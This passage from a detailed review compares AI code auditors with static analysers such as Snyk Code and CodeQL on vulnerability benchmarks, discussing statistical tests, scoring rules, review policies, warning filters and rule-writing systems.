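| | Opus 5 found it | Opus 5 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code found it | 73 | 16 |
| Snyk Code missed it | 12 | 7 |

The 73 flaws that both tools found and the 7 that both missed don't favour either tool. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the 28 discordant flaws, which one tool found and the other missed. If the tools were equally good, either would be equally likely to have found each discordant flaw. The test therefore treats these flaws as fair coin tosses and calculates the probability that 28 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 12.

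There are 2²⁸, or 268,435,456, possible sequences of 28 tosses. Of these, 40,116,600 (14.9%) split evenly, 14 to 14, and another 27.9% split 15 to 13 in either direction. The remaining 57.2% are at least as uneven as 16 to 12, which gives the p-value of 0.57 that Tal and colleagues report.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found this exact version of the test too cautious and recommend one that counts only half the probability of the observed split. That lowers the p-value here to 0.46, still well above the usual 0.05 threshold. With 28 discordant flaws, the split would have to be at least 20 to 8 for the exact p-value to fall below 0.05.

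So the test doesn't establish the order of the top two, as Tal and colleagues acknowledge. They drew 4,000 random sets of 20 applications from the original 20, allowing repeats, and Snyk Code came first in 74% of them. When they rescored the same output under 20 other rules, Snyk Code came first under 18, and Opus 5 came first under the two that were most lenient about location.

Concluding that the two tools are equally good would be just as wrong. A p-value of 0.57 doesn't mean there is a 57% chance that they are equally good. As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, the calculation assumes equality, so it can't measure how likely equality is. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends confidence intervals and equivalence tests for arguing that a difference is absent or too small to matter.

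From the counts above, the approximate 95% interval for Snyk Code's lead is −6 to +14 flaws, or about −6 to +13 percentage points. This is too wide to show that the tools are equivalent, which would require the whole interval to lie within a margin chosen beforehand as too small to matter, say 5 points either way. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since flaws in the same application are not independent of each other. Separating the two tools would take a corpus many times larger.

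The benchmark can detect bigger differences. With the same command and effort, Opus 5 found 14 flaws that Sonnet 5 missed and missed 2 that Sonnet 5 found (p = 0.004).

McNemar's test also treats each tool's list of findings as fixed, although an AI configuration might produce a different list if run again. Each AI configuration ran only once per application. Snyk Code ran three times and gave identical findings.

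Snyk's previous benchmark provides some evidence on this variation. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five Claude configurations five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. When a configuration found a flaw on the reference list, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 cases). Of the 161 findings not on the list, 80 appeared in only one run.

That suggests recall is steadier than the rest of an AI auditor's output. But the reference list consisted of Snyk Code's own findings, a finding only had to name the right class of flaw to count as a match, and the models were older. Even slight variation in recall would matter when only four flaws separate the leaders.

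Findings that recur in every run aren't always correct, either. In all 25 runs on one application, the models reported SQL injection into a function that only prints the database command and returns an empty list. On another application, they reported an SQL injection in all 25 runs that was probably real and that Snyk Code had missed.

### The flaws that only one tool found

Of the 16 flaws that Snyk Code found and Opus 5 missed, 13 lie within a single file. Six of the 16 are open redirects, in which a link to a trusted site sends the visitor to a site the attacker chose. Three are cross-site scripting, two are path traversal and two are prototype pollution, which lets an attacker change properties shared by all objects in a JavaScript program. Snyk Code found all 11 open redirects and all 16 path traversals in the reference set.

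The 12 flaws that only Opus 5 found cover seven classes, and seven of the 12 span more than one file. Three, all missed by Snyk Code, concern authorization, or who may do what. In two of these, a program saves every field a visitor submits, including fields the visitor shouldn't control. In the third, a visitor can reach someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request, as in the misdirected invoice example. Three cases can't establish a rate, but they fit the expectation that a language model can work out a rule about who owns what, while a data-flow rule has nothing to match.

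VulnBench 2.0 has only three authorization flaws, which may also explain why Snyk Code did so well. RealVuln counted an application without a login check as flawed, and a missing check has no path from source to sink. VulnBench 2.0 lists flaws with such paths, which are what data-flow analysers look for. Opus 5 would probably have come out ahead if the list had 30 authorization flaws.

Both tools did poorly on cross-site scripting that starts in server code and ends in the visitor's browser. Of the five such flaws on the list that span multiple files, Snyk Code found none and Opus 5 found two.

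Snyk Code and Opus 5 together found 101 of the flaws on the list, and the other five comparable configurations added none. Of the seven, only Snyk Code found flaws that all the others missed. It found 10 of these, or 5 if one finding may count for two flaws that end at the same dangerous call.

Tal and colleagues then looked for real flaws missing from their list. They reviewed 15 groups of findings that at least three configurations from at least two families of tools had reported and Snyk Code had not. AI agents did the first two rounds of checking, and one author made the final decision. Thirteen of the 15 were real, and eight of those were not on the list. Snyk Code turned out to have reported the cause of one of the eight, and the researchers reproduced the other seven on running applications.

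Four of the seven flaws are cross-site scripting, and the others are an SQL injection, a prototype pollution and a form that saves fields it shouldn't. In six of them the attacker's data passes through code from an outside library, as in Hurlin's sarge example, where CodeQL failed to track the data through the library. Together, the Codex Security configurations reported all seven, the Claude Code configurations six, and DeepSec three. Snyk released a new rule for one of them, and on 28 October Snyk Code still missed the other six.

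Adding these seven flaws to the reference set could change the order at the top. Snyk Code would have 89 of 115. Opus 5 at xhigh effort reported between three and six of the seven, so it would have between 88 and 91 if all those reports earned credit. But the search favoured the AI tools because it covered only flaws that Snyk Code had missed. Nobody searched in the same way for real flaws among the 40 Snyk Code findings that earned no credit in the scored classes.

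### Claude Code's review policy

Opus 5 missed most of the open redirects partly because of its instructions. Under *security-review.md*, the public text of Claude Code's command, the model should report open redirects and prototype pollution only at extremely high confidence. The file contains a long list of things not to report, including regular expressions that an attacker can make run extremely slowly (ReDoS, a type of denial of service). The aim is to avoid wasting reviewers' time: "Better to miss some theoretical issues than flood the report with false positives."

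These three classes account for 20 of the 108 flaws. Snyk Code found 18 of the 20 and Opus 5 found 9. Another seven are cross-site scripting flaws in applications that use React or Angular, for which the command has a separate rule. Of the remaining 81 flaws, Opus 5 found 71 and Snyk Code found 67. The three classes therefore account for more than the whole gap between the two tools.

Opus 5 might simply be bad at finding open redirects, so Tal and colleagues ran a control. They gave the same model at the same effort a plain request to audit the code in place of /security-review, and fixed the thresholds for success before they looked at the results by class. The control finished on 19 of the 20 applications:

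| Flaws found on those 19 applications | With /security-review | Without it | Snyk Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the three restricted classes (of 20) | 9 | 16 | 18 |
| All flaws (of 105) | 83 | 93 | 87 |

In the restricted classes, the two versions of Opus 5 disagreed on seven flaws, and the version without the command found all seven. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of a split that uneven would be 2 × (½)⁷, or 0.016. On the other flaws they scored almost the same. This comparison comes from a single run a month after the main test, but the instructions very probably explain most of the gap in the restricted classes.

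Without the policy, Opus 5 overtakes Snyk Code, by 93 flaws to 87. Opus 5 found 11 flaws that Snyk Code missed, and Snyk Code found 5 that Opus 5 missed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.21 for that split, so this lead isn't statistically significant either. The control does show that much of the difference in which flaws the tools found, with Snyk Code finding the open redirects, came from a decision Anthropic had made about one command.

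The policy seems to have helped very little here. Precision was 75% with it and 73% without it, and the run without it cost 37% less. Applications with planted flaws may be a poor test of its benefit, though. When Li and colleagues ran Claude Code on current projects, with other instructions and an older model, 103 of its 131 findings were false. On code like that, a strict policy could save a lot of triage.

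The benchmark also used the command for a job that Anthropic hadn't designed it for. The command's text instructs the model to review the changes on a branch and not to comment on existing problems, but VulnBench 2.0 gave it whole applications and a separate instruction to find everything. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* describes the command as a single pass over a branch and offers a separate plugin, which uses a team of agents, for scanning a whole codebase. The benchmark didn't include the plugin. Anthropic also lists ReDoS and open redirects among the flaws that its Claude Security product reports, so the command's restriction doesn't apply to everything that runs on Claude. Users can also customise the command, according to Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*.

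The configuration that received Snyk Code's findings found only 80 flaws, though one would expect it to approach the combined total of 101. The same set-up without those findings found 81 in a later run. Opus 5 at xhigh effort had also found each of those 80, so the agent reported none of the 16 flaws that Snyk Code found and Opus 5 missed, at least not in a form that earned credit. The policy could explain the omission of the nine that belong to the restricted classes, but not of the path traversals. Nobody recorded what Snyk Code returned to the agent, so it is hard to say at what stage the rest were lost.

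### Right file, wrong line

Codex Security's scores depend heavily on the two-line rule. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it found 34 flaws under that rule and 80 when naming the right file was enough. In one typical case, a program builds a system command from text that an attacker can influence. Codex Security reported line 10, where the function begins, but the dangerous call is on line 16.

Tal and colleagues rescored the same findings with stricter and looser limits:

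| Flaws found (of 108) | Exact line | Within 2 lines | Within 10 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 85 | 89 | 89 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5, xhigh effort | 79 | 85 | 85 to 88 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 | 45 | 61 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 | 35 | 63 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 34 | 71 |

GPT-5.6 Sol goes from the worst of the three Codex Security models to the best when the allowed distance between the reported line and the flaw widens from two lines to ten. Its precision would rise from 13% to about 30% if a finding only had to name the right file. Whether Sol is worth 35 times the price of Luna therefore depends partly on how far from the reported line a developer is willing to look.

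Tal and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that a developer needs line-level evidence to act on a finding. That is fair for a long function with several suspicious calls, or for software that tries to fix flaws automatically, but the rule seems too harsh for a person who opens a ten-line function at its first line. The function-level rule that Lipp and colleagues used for static analysers would have accepted line 10. The file-level score is too generous, since a file can contain thousands of lines, but the strict score of 34 clearly understates what Codex Security noticed.

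Codex Security also ran only in its standard mode. OpenAI's *Run a deep security scan* describes a slower mode that searches more thoroughly and varies less between runs.

Most of the flaws that DeepSec missed with Opus 5 were missed before the model read any code. An ordinary program first selects the files for the model to read, and for 52 of the 108 flaws it selected no file on the flaw's path. In one Python application, it selected only a packaging configuration file. Opus 5 found 37 of the other 56 flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol reported nothing in 16 of its 20 runs, possibly because of a fault in the connection between the scanner and the model.

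### Snyk's role and the planted flaws

Snyk's staff wrote the list of flaws, the scoring rule and one of the tools tested, Snyk Code, whose product owner is a co-author. Tal and colleagues disclose this and have published the applications, the answers, the scorer and the raw output, so anyone can rescore the tools. Some of the possible bias is too small to explain the main result. For example, five of the applications had appeared in Snyk's product demonstrations, but without them Snyk Code found 74 of 87 flaws and Opus 5 found 72.

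The planted flaws are a harder problem. GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models wrote some of them, and models from the same families then had to find them. A model may recognise patterns typical of its own output, which would favour the AI tools. However, some of the prompts for planting flaws contained examples from a Snyk vulnerability database, which would favour Snyk Code. The prompts also included an instruction to keep flaws that Snyk Code missed. Nobody recorded which model or prompt produced which flaw, so neither effect can be measured.

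Planted flaws also tend to be easier to find than natural ones, which is how Lipp and colleagues explained the high scores in older studies of static analysers. The recall of around 80% on both sides is therefore probably higher than either would achieve on natural flaws. Planting new flaws does make it less likely that a model read about them during training, a problem that affected the six academic studies.

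Snyk Code was the only static analyser in the test, and its 82% doesn't apply to other analysers. CodeQL found 14% of the flaws in the real projects that Li and colleagues used, using rules that the researchers had picked for the purpose. A team that relies on CodeQL or Semgrep may have much more to gain from an AI auditor than one that uses Snyk Code.

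## AI used together with static analysis

Snyk Code and Opus 5 together found 101 of the 108 flaws in VulnBench 2.0, more than either found alone. That total combines two separate lists, but many newer tools integrate the methods more closely. A language model can filter a static analyser's warnings, write or extend its rules, or act as an agent that runs the analyser as one of its tools. Filtering can improve precision, while better rules can improve recall, so a claim that AI "improves" static analysis is incomplete unless it specifies which of the two increased.

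### Filtering warnings

Kosman, of the security company CyberArk, counted 90,288 CodeQL warnings on four open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, in *Flaw And Order*. At three minutes per warning, checking them all would take about 4,500 hours. Kosman's tool, Vulnhalla, gives each warning to a language model, which retrieves the related code, answers set questions about it (such as where a variable is declared and what size it has), and then keeps or rejects the warning. For one CodeQL rule, the model cut 189 warnings to 16, of which two were real flaws. Kosman does not report how many of the 173 rejected warnings were real flaws.

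*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measured how many false alarms AI agents remove from static analysers' warnings and how many real flaws they wrongly reject. Four analysers ran on the OWASP Benchmark's Java test cases, and at least one flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 safe cases (98.3%). Three agent programs, each running on three different models, then judged whether the warnings were real. The best pairing, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, cut the share of safe cases still flagged to 6.3%, but it also rejected 314 of 1,411 real flaws. Precision rose from about 52% to 93%, while recall fell from nearly 100% to 78%.

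The filter wrongly rejected about 1% of the SQL injections but 85% of the weak hashing flaws, which it tended to classify as departures from best practice rather than vulnerabilities.

The starting point also makes the filter look better than it would in ordinary use. CodeQL alone flagged 68% of the safe cases, compared with 98% for the four analysers together. Because the four flagged almost every test case, safe or not, their warnings gave almost no indication of which cases were vulnerable. The agent was in effect auditing the whole benchmark itself, with a hint about where to look.

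Xiong and Zhang also tested the filters on 50 CodeQL warnings from real Java projects, 31 of them false. Their summary highlights that agents identified up to 93.3% of the false alarms. The published percentages imply these counts for the agent program that reached that figure, OpenHands:

| Model in OpenHands | False alarms removed | Real findings wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
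| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

The filter with the best headline figure discarded two thirds of the real findings. The sample is small, but a team that let GPT-5 delete warnings automatically would probably miss many real flaws.

A third test, of SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, was more encouraging. It used 50 CodeQL warnings on C and C++ projects whose flaws developers had fixed 10 to 12 months after the model's training data ended. The agent removed 21 of the 22 false alarms and only one of the 28 real findings. But some of the warnings were about things like unused variables, so these figures are weaker evidence about security flaws than they appear.

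On the same sample, Xiong and Zhang removed the agent's abilities one at a time. Accuracy fell from 96% to 44% when the agent could not open other files. With a single prompt containing every file the full agent had read, accuracy was only 70%, so the agent benefited from searching step by step as well as from seeing more code.

Another option is to let an analyser make the final decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, in which a model copies the code around a warning into a small program and the analyser Frama-C/Eva checks whether the reported error can occur there. EVIDENT removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms, depending on the model, without removing any confirmed flaws. Filters that let the model decide removed some confirmed flaws with every model tested. However, EVIDENT does not check whether the small program preserves every way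 of triggering the error in the original. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026), the model only explains the analyser's findings to a developer.

None of these filters can find a flaw the analyser never reported. A filtered analyser's recall is the analyser's own recall multiplied by the share of real findings the filter keeps. CodeQL found 14% of the flaws in the project-scale test by Li and colleagues. A perfect filter would leave that at 14%, and one that kept 78% of real findings would lower it to 11%.

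A filter can still raise recall indirectly. Kosman points out that a loose rule that produces too many false alarms for people to triage may be usable if a model filters the results first. The extra flaws would come from the looser rules, though, and the filter would have to keep them.

### Writing the analyser's rules

Li, Dutta and Naik (2024) built IRIS, a system that automates the kind of work Hurlin did by hand for the sarge library. It takes a Java project and a class of flaw to look for. CodeQL lists the library functions the project calls and the parameters of its public functions. A language model labels those that could be sources or sinks for that class of flaw, and CodeQL searches for paths from sources to sinks. The model then checks each path, along with the surrounding code, and rejects any it classifies as harmless.

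For example, cron-utils, a library for handling schedules, puts a visitor's text into an error message and passes the message to a function that can execute commands inside it. CodeQL's standard rules cover more than 360 Java library modules but did not treat that function as a sink, a place where untrusted input can do harm. With the model's labels, CodeQL reported eight paths. The model rejected five and kept three, including the real one.

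Li, Dutta and Naik tested IRIS on 120 known flaws in 120 Java projects averaging more than 300,000 lines of code. CodeQL found 27 of the flaws (23%) and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 (46%). IRIS's filter can't add findings, so the whole gain in recall must come from its labels. Precision improved much less. On average, about 85% of IRIS's findings were false, compared with 90% of CodeQL's.

*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write whole checkers, the plug-in programs that contain the Clang Static Analyzer's rules. Given a past fix to the Linux kernel, the model describes the mistake that was fixed, plans how to detect it and writes the checker. KNighter keeps a checker only if it raises more warnings on the old code than on the fixed code, then has the model refine any that produce too many false alarms.

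One fix corrected a driver that reserved memory with a kernel function but didn't check for the null pointer the function returns when it fails. The checker written from that fix found three new flaws of the same kind elsewhere in the kernel. The function appears over 7,000 times in kernel code, so asking a model to read every use would be expensive. Writing a checker with OpenAI's o3-mini model cost about $0.24 per fix, and running the checker needs no model.

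KNighter produced 37 usable checkers from 61 fixes. Sixteen of these reported nothing on the current kernel. A model filtered the output of the rest, leaving 90 reports, of which 61 were real. KNighter found 92 new bugs in total, including those from another 100 fixes. Developers confirmed 77, and 16 received CVEs.

Yang and colleagues also ran Smatch, an analyser that kernel developers use widely, and it reported none of the real bugs KNighter found. This is good evidence that the new rules detect something different, but it doesn't show that KNighter finds more bugs. Developers have probably fixed many of the bugs Smatch can detect, and nobody counted the real bugs among Smatch's 4,840 current reports. KNighter also had trouble with buffer overflows and with code that uses memory after releasing it, two of the main kinds of memory flaw.

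*ARQ* (2026) describes a system that refines existing CodeQL queries for C and C++ by testing them against small programs that it writes and runs. *QLCoder* (2025) describes one that writes a query for Java code from the description of a known CVE. It succeeded on 31 of 48 path traversals but on only 2 of 10 flaws involving authentication, permissions or access control. Similarly, Snyk Code missed all three authorization flaws in VulnBench 2.0. A query written for a known flaw is useful only if it also finds similar flaws elsewhere.

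### Giving an agent the analyser as a tool

In *CMind* (2026), a model chooses which analyses to run to locate a reported memory bug in C code. Conventional tools then run them, because models often make mistakes when tracing calls and data themselves.

In a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *A Hybrid Multi-Agent Architecture for Enhancing CodeQL Static Analysis*, De Rosa (2026) gave CodeQL to a more general agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent reviewed 26 Python files from real projects, each labelled with one known SQL injection, cross-site scripting or command injection flaw. It named the right type of flaw for 20 files, while CodeQL did so for three. A second agent then described the gaps in CodeQL's rules, and a third tried to write queries to fill them.

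The thesis's main result is an F-score of 0.774 for the agent and 0.209 for CodeQL, averaged over the three classes. That average includes only 5 of the agent's 64 findings that did not match a file's label, and 2 of CodeQL's 31. Counting them all lowers the scores to 0.364 and 0.100, which still puts the agent well ahead. Some of the unmatched findings may be real flaws, since each file has only one label.

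CodeQL was at a disadvantage because it received single files without the projects around them, so it probably couldn't detect some of the sources and sinks. It also can't have contributed much to the agent's score, because at least 17 of the agent's 20 correct answers were for files where CodeQL had missed the flaw. De Rosa did not run the agent without CodeQL, so the thesis can't show whether the combination beats GPT-5.2 alone.

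The query-writing agent did worse: none of its three queries compiled, and one contained only comments. KNighter's better record is probably due largely to preparation. Its developers spent about 40 hours writing three worked examples, supplied helper functions and allowed up to ten attempts per fix, compared with three per query for De Rosa's agent.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether an analyser's output helps a model. The models were given vulnerable and fixed versions of C and C++ functions, along with notes from an analyser built for the study. True notes raised accuracy by two percentage points, which was within the margin of error. Notes falsely stating that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms did no significant harm, because the models usually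 looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

Checking each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not significant. The models could already see the whole function, so accurate notes could add little. Notes that describe a path across several files might help more. In VulnBench 2.0, though, Claude Code found 80 flaws with Snyk Code's findings and 81 without them.

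### Merging two lists of verdicts

Ramires, Bashir and colleagues, in *Friends or Foes?*, combined the verdicts of separate tools on SQL injection in PHP code. They used two analysers (KAVe and SonarQube), GPT-4o, and a small Qwen model that they had trained for the task. Across seven datasets, they report that combining tools raised the F-score by 17% to 60% on average. These gains are best cases that a real product could not reach, as one of the smaller datasets shows:

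| 39 test cases, 13 of them vulnerable | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 14 |
| Trained Qwen model | 0 | 0 |
| Published score for the pair | 13 | 0 |

Qwen called every case safe, including the 27 that GPT-4o called unsafe. Of those 27, 13 were vulnerable and 14 were not, and no rule that uses only the two models' verdicts can tell which were which. The published score is possible only if the pair is counted as correct whenever either model is right, which requires already knowing the correct answers.

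The overall result has the same problem. For KAVe, GPT-4o and Qwen together, Ramires and colleagues report 832 of 848 flaws found with 5 false alarms, an F-score of 0.99. Reporting everything flagged by any of the three would find the same 832 flaws, but with at least 2,730 false alarms, the number GPT-4o raised alone, and an F-score of at most 0.38. The combination also finds only 13 more flaws than GPT-4o, which found 819 by itself. The study shows that the tools make different mistakes, but it does not show that anyone can tell which tool is right when they disagree.

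### Removing one part at a time

When a product contains both a model and a static analyser, comparing it with a static analyser can't settle whether AI does better than static analysis. If the product does better, the model may have improved the analyser's results or found the flaws without it. Telling which happened requires at least three runs on the same code: the full product, the product without its analyser, and the product without its model.

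The main comparisons behind these systems usually leave out at least one of those runs:

| System | Main comparison | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | CodeQL alone | Would GPT-4 find as much without CodeQL? |
| KNighter | Smatch, a different analyser | Would a model reading the kernel directly find the same bugs? |
| De Rosa's agent | CodeQL alone | Does the agent gain anything from CodeQL? |
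| Xiong and Zhang's filters | Unfiltered warnings and simpler filters | Do the warnings help the model? |

*Less Is More* (2026) similarly criticises IRIS, QLCoder and two related systems for not comparing, under controlled conditions, designs that give the model more or less of the work. The run without the analyser matters because a strong agent may not need one. Li and colleagues also found that the general coding agents had higher recall than specialised AI tools, including one that puts a model's answers into ready-made CodeQL queries.

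*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) shows how informative these runs can be. It describes SCAN-MCP, which looks for flaws in servers that give AI models access to outside tools. SCAN-MCP uses static slicing, a technique that keeps only the code relevant to a given operation, and then filters the model's reports by checking them against the source code and known patterns. The researchers ran several versions on the same 100 servers with the same model. The published precision figures imply these counts:

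| Version | Reports | Confirmed flaws | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| Without static slicing | 215 | 46 | 21% |
| Without the filters | 519 | 168 | 32% |

Slicing improved both precision and recall, since removing it lost 78 confirmed flaws and added false alarms. The filters raised precision but lowered recall. Without them, the system found 44 more real flaws but produced 369 more reports to check.

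## Tests of AI auditors on flaws from real project histories

Snyk's benchmark relied largely on planted flaws. Other researchers use flaws that developers introduced in real projects. They give an AI auditor the code as it stood at the time, without the later report and fix, and ask it to find the flaw. The best models found about three quarters of the flaws in one such test and about two thirds in another. But these tests mostly compare AI auditors with one another, so they don't show whether static analysers and fuzzers would have done worse.

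### Changes that introduced a flaw

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested AI auditors as reviewers of proposed code changes. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, comes from a group at the University of Illinois that includes three of the developers of KNighter. It has 265 cases from nine widely used projects written in C, C++ and Rust, among them the browser Firefox, the encryption library OpenSSL and V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. (The project-scale test by Li and colleagues also had 265 flaws, but they are different ones.)

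Most earlier benchmarks of this type reversed the later fix, which produces a small change centred on the faulty lines. SecPRBench uses the original change that introduced the flaw, including its unrelated edits. Its median change touches four files and 173 lines.

To check that a change introduced the flaw, the researchers ran the same attack input on three versions of the program: before the change, after it, and after the change plus the later repair. The failure had to appear only in the second version. Of the 265 cases, 217 passed automatic checks, mostly of this kind. People judged the other 48, which include flaws that depend on timing. In seven cases, the change under review was instead an attempted repair that left the flaw in place.

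Each AI auditor received the changed lines, the developer's description of the change and the project's code, but no project history and no web access. A finding counted only if it explained the root cause. In one case, from the program Wasmtime, a change altered how one function numbers its tables, but an unchanged caller still used the old numbering. A finding had to connect the two, so a general warning that the call might read out of bounds did not count, even though it pointed at the right line.

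The judge was Claude Opus 5.5, one of the eight language models under test. This conflict of interest seems to have mattered little. When the researchers replaced the judge with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 5.5's own result changed on seven cases, four in one direction and three in the other. The two judges agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. The researchers examined 25 disagreements by hand and sided with Opus 5.5 in 21.

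| Model | Flaws found (of 265) | Recall | Misses with a finding in the right file | Recall if the right file were enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 46 of 58 | 95% |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 39 of 63 | 91% |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 62 of 67 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 58 of 69 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 82 of 108 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 63 of 117 | 80% |
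| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 66 of 118 | 80% |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 110 of 179 | 74% |

McNemar's test shows no significant difference between any two of the top four models. Each model reviewed each change only once, so a gap of 11 flaws could easily be due to chance. All four did clearly better than the other four. Newer models also do better than slightly older ones. With the same harness and effort, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol found.

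Price did not reliably predict results. GPT-6 luna cost an estimated two cents per change and GPT-5.6 sol 74 cents, but luna found only one fewer flaw. Among the leading models, Opus 5.5 cost 44 cents and took 1.4 minutes per change, while GLM 5.3 cost $4.99 and took 21 minutes.

OpenAI's Codex Security harness lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly in cases where it reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the changes it completed, and it more than tripled the number of findings.

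Together, the eight models found 242 of the 265 flaws, only one more than the top four found, and all eight missed the other 23. If their misses were independent, the chance that all eight missed a given flaw would be the product of their miss rates, about 0.02%, and the expected number of such flaws would be 0.05. The models therefore clearly tend to miss the same flaws. Some of the 23 may be hard to find, the judge's criteria may be too strict for others, and the models may have learned from much of the same material. The results can't separate these explanations, but they suggest that running more models of the same sort soon stops helping.

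### The right file with the wrong explanation

The eight models missed flaws 779 times in total. In 526 of those cases (68%), the model reported a problem in a file that holds the flaw, but the judge rejected the explanation. In 168 cases the model reported nothing, and in 73 it reported only problems in other files.

A nine-line change to the download tool curl left a piece of data pointing into memory that the program frees when a connection closes, so the program could later read memory it no longer owned. All eight models reported something in the affected file. Four reported a memory leak, and the three GPT models reported a logic error. A developer who believed the leak report might well free the memory earlier and leave the real flaw in place.

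A rule based only on location would have counted all 526 as successes. If the credited findings also named a right file, average recall would rise from 63% to 88%. MiniMax M3, the weakest model, would go from 86 flaws to 196, the same as Opus 5.5 under the strict rule. GLM 5.3 would move from third place to first, and GPT-6 sol from second to fourth. Naming the right file is easy in this test because the reviewer receives a list of changed files and the flaw is nearly always in one of them.

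A rule that credits any finding in the right file barely distinguishes vulnerable code from safe code. SecPRBench pairs each change with a version that includes the later fix, and the models reviewed both. The rule would count the flaw as found in 88% of reviews of the flawed versions and in 75% of reviews of the fixed versions, where the flaw was no longer present.

Yang and colleagues report that the judge never credited a finding on a repaired change. The scoring rule nearly guarantees this, because a finding earns credit only if the flaw is present. A model that wrongly insists the flaw is still in the repaired code earns no credit, so the result doesn't show that the models avoid false alarms, and SecPRBench doesn't measure precision. The models averaged between 1.6 and 3.6 findings per flawed change and between 1.2 and 3.4 per repaired one, and nobody checked how many of the extra findings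 were real.

The strict rule may be somewhat too harsh. About half of the 526 rejected findings named the right function, and a careful developer who looked there might work out the real problem. Some findings may also describe a different, genuine flaw nearby. The researchers re-examined only a sample of the judge's decisions. A rate that reflected the reports' usefulness to developers would probably lie between 63% and 88%, and closer to 63% for those who feed the reports into software that writes fixes automatically.

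Test scores may also be inflated if the flaws were in a model's training data. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce a high percentage of old Firefox CVEs, but was unsure how far to trust the result because the model might have seen some of them in training. It then moved on to looking for new flaws.

SecPRBench allows a partial check, because some of its flaws became public after certain models' training data ended. After adjustment for the mix of projects and flaw types, recall on the later flaws was 6 to 10 points lower for four of the five models that allow the comparison, and 3 points higher for the fifth, GPT-6 sol. All five differences are within the margin of error. GPT-6 sol is the only one of the top four models that could be checked. The training data of Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 extends to June 2026, the month of the benchmark's latest fixes, and GLM 5.3 has no published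 cutoff.

### Flaws that an AI auditor had already found

AISLE sells an AI auditor and keeps a public Hall of Fame of the CVEs credited to it, which had 287 entries in July 2026. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) took 95 of these from eight open-source projects and tested whether ten cheap models could find them again. All the authors disclose that they worked for AISLE or had ties to it, and they have published the data and raw results.

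HoF-Bench gives the scanner more help than SecPRBench does in one respect, by telling it which files to read. There are one to seven files per flaw, with a median of 911 lines in total. The scanner isn't told what is wrong with them. A model reads the files and reports up to five findings, then three rounds of review and a final decision remove the weak ones. The judge, GPT-5.6 terra, credits a finding only if it matches the CVE's code path, cause, attack condition and consequences.

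It is hard to say how much the choice of files helps, but a smaller test suggests that narrowing the search can make a large difference. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, the company behind the analyser of the same name, gave public models some code in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found a flaw. The open model Qwen 3.6-plus identified the right function in one of eight attempts when given the whole file, and matched the best models in six of eight when given only that function. HoF-Bench supplies whole files, so the model still has to find the right function, but it does not have to pick a few files out of thousands.

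Over four passes, the best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%), and the weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38. Each model found about 12 to 20 more flaws in four passes than in one. On average, a single pass found 68% of the flaws the same model found in four.

Extra passes help less than they would if each pass were independent, as the earlier example of a flaw with a 30% chance of discovery per run assumed. Simecek and colleagues fitted one statistical model with independent passes and another in which passes tend to agree, and the second fitted the results much better. A flaw that an AI model has missed three times is therefore more likely to be missed on the fourth pass than it would be if the passes were independent.

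Switching models helped slightly more than repeating one. One pass from each of the top four models would find 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 from four passes of GPT-5.6 luna. Twelve passes spread over three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while the four GPT-5.6 luna passes cost $128. Having a model first write a short security briefing about the code helped less. It raised successes across all models from 493 to 514 out of 950, but it also raised distinct findings from 1,664 to 2,088, which is about 20 more findings to triage for each extra success.

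The largest differences were between programming languages:

| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Found by no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

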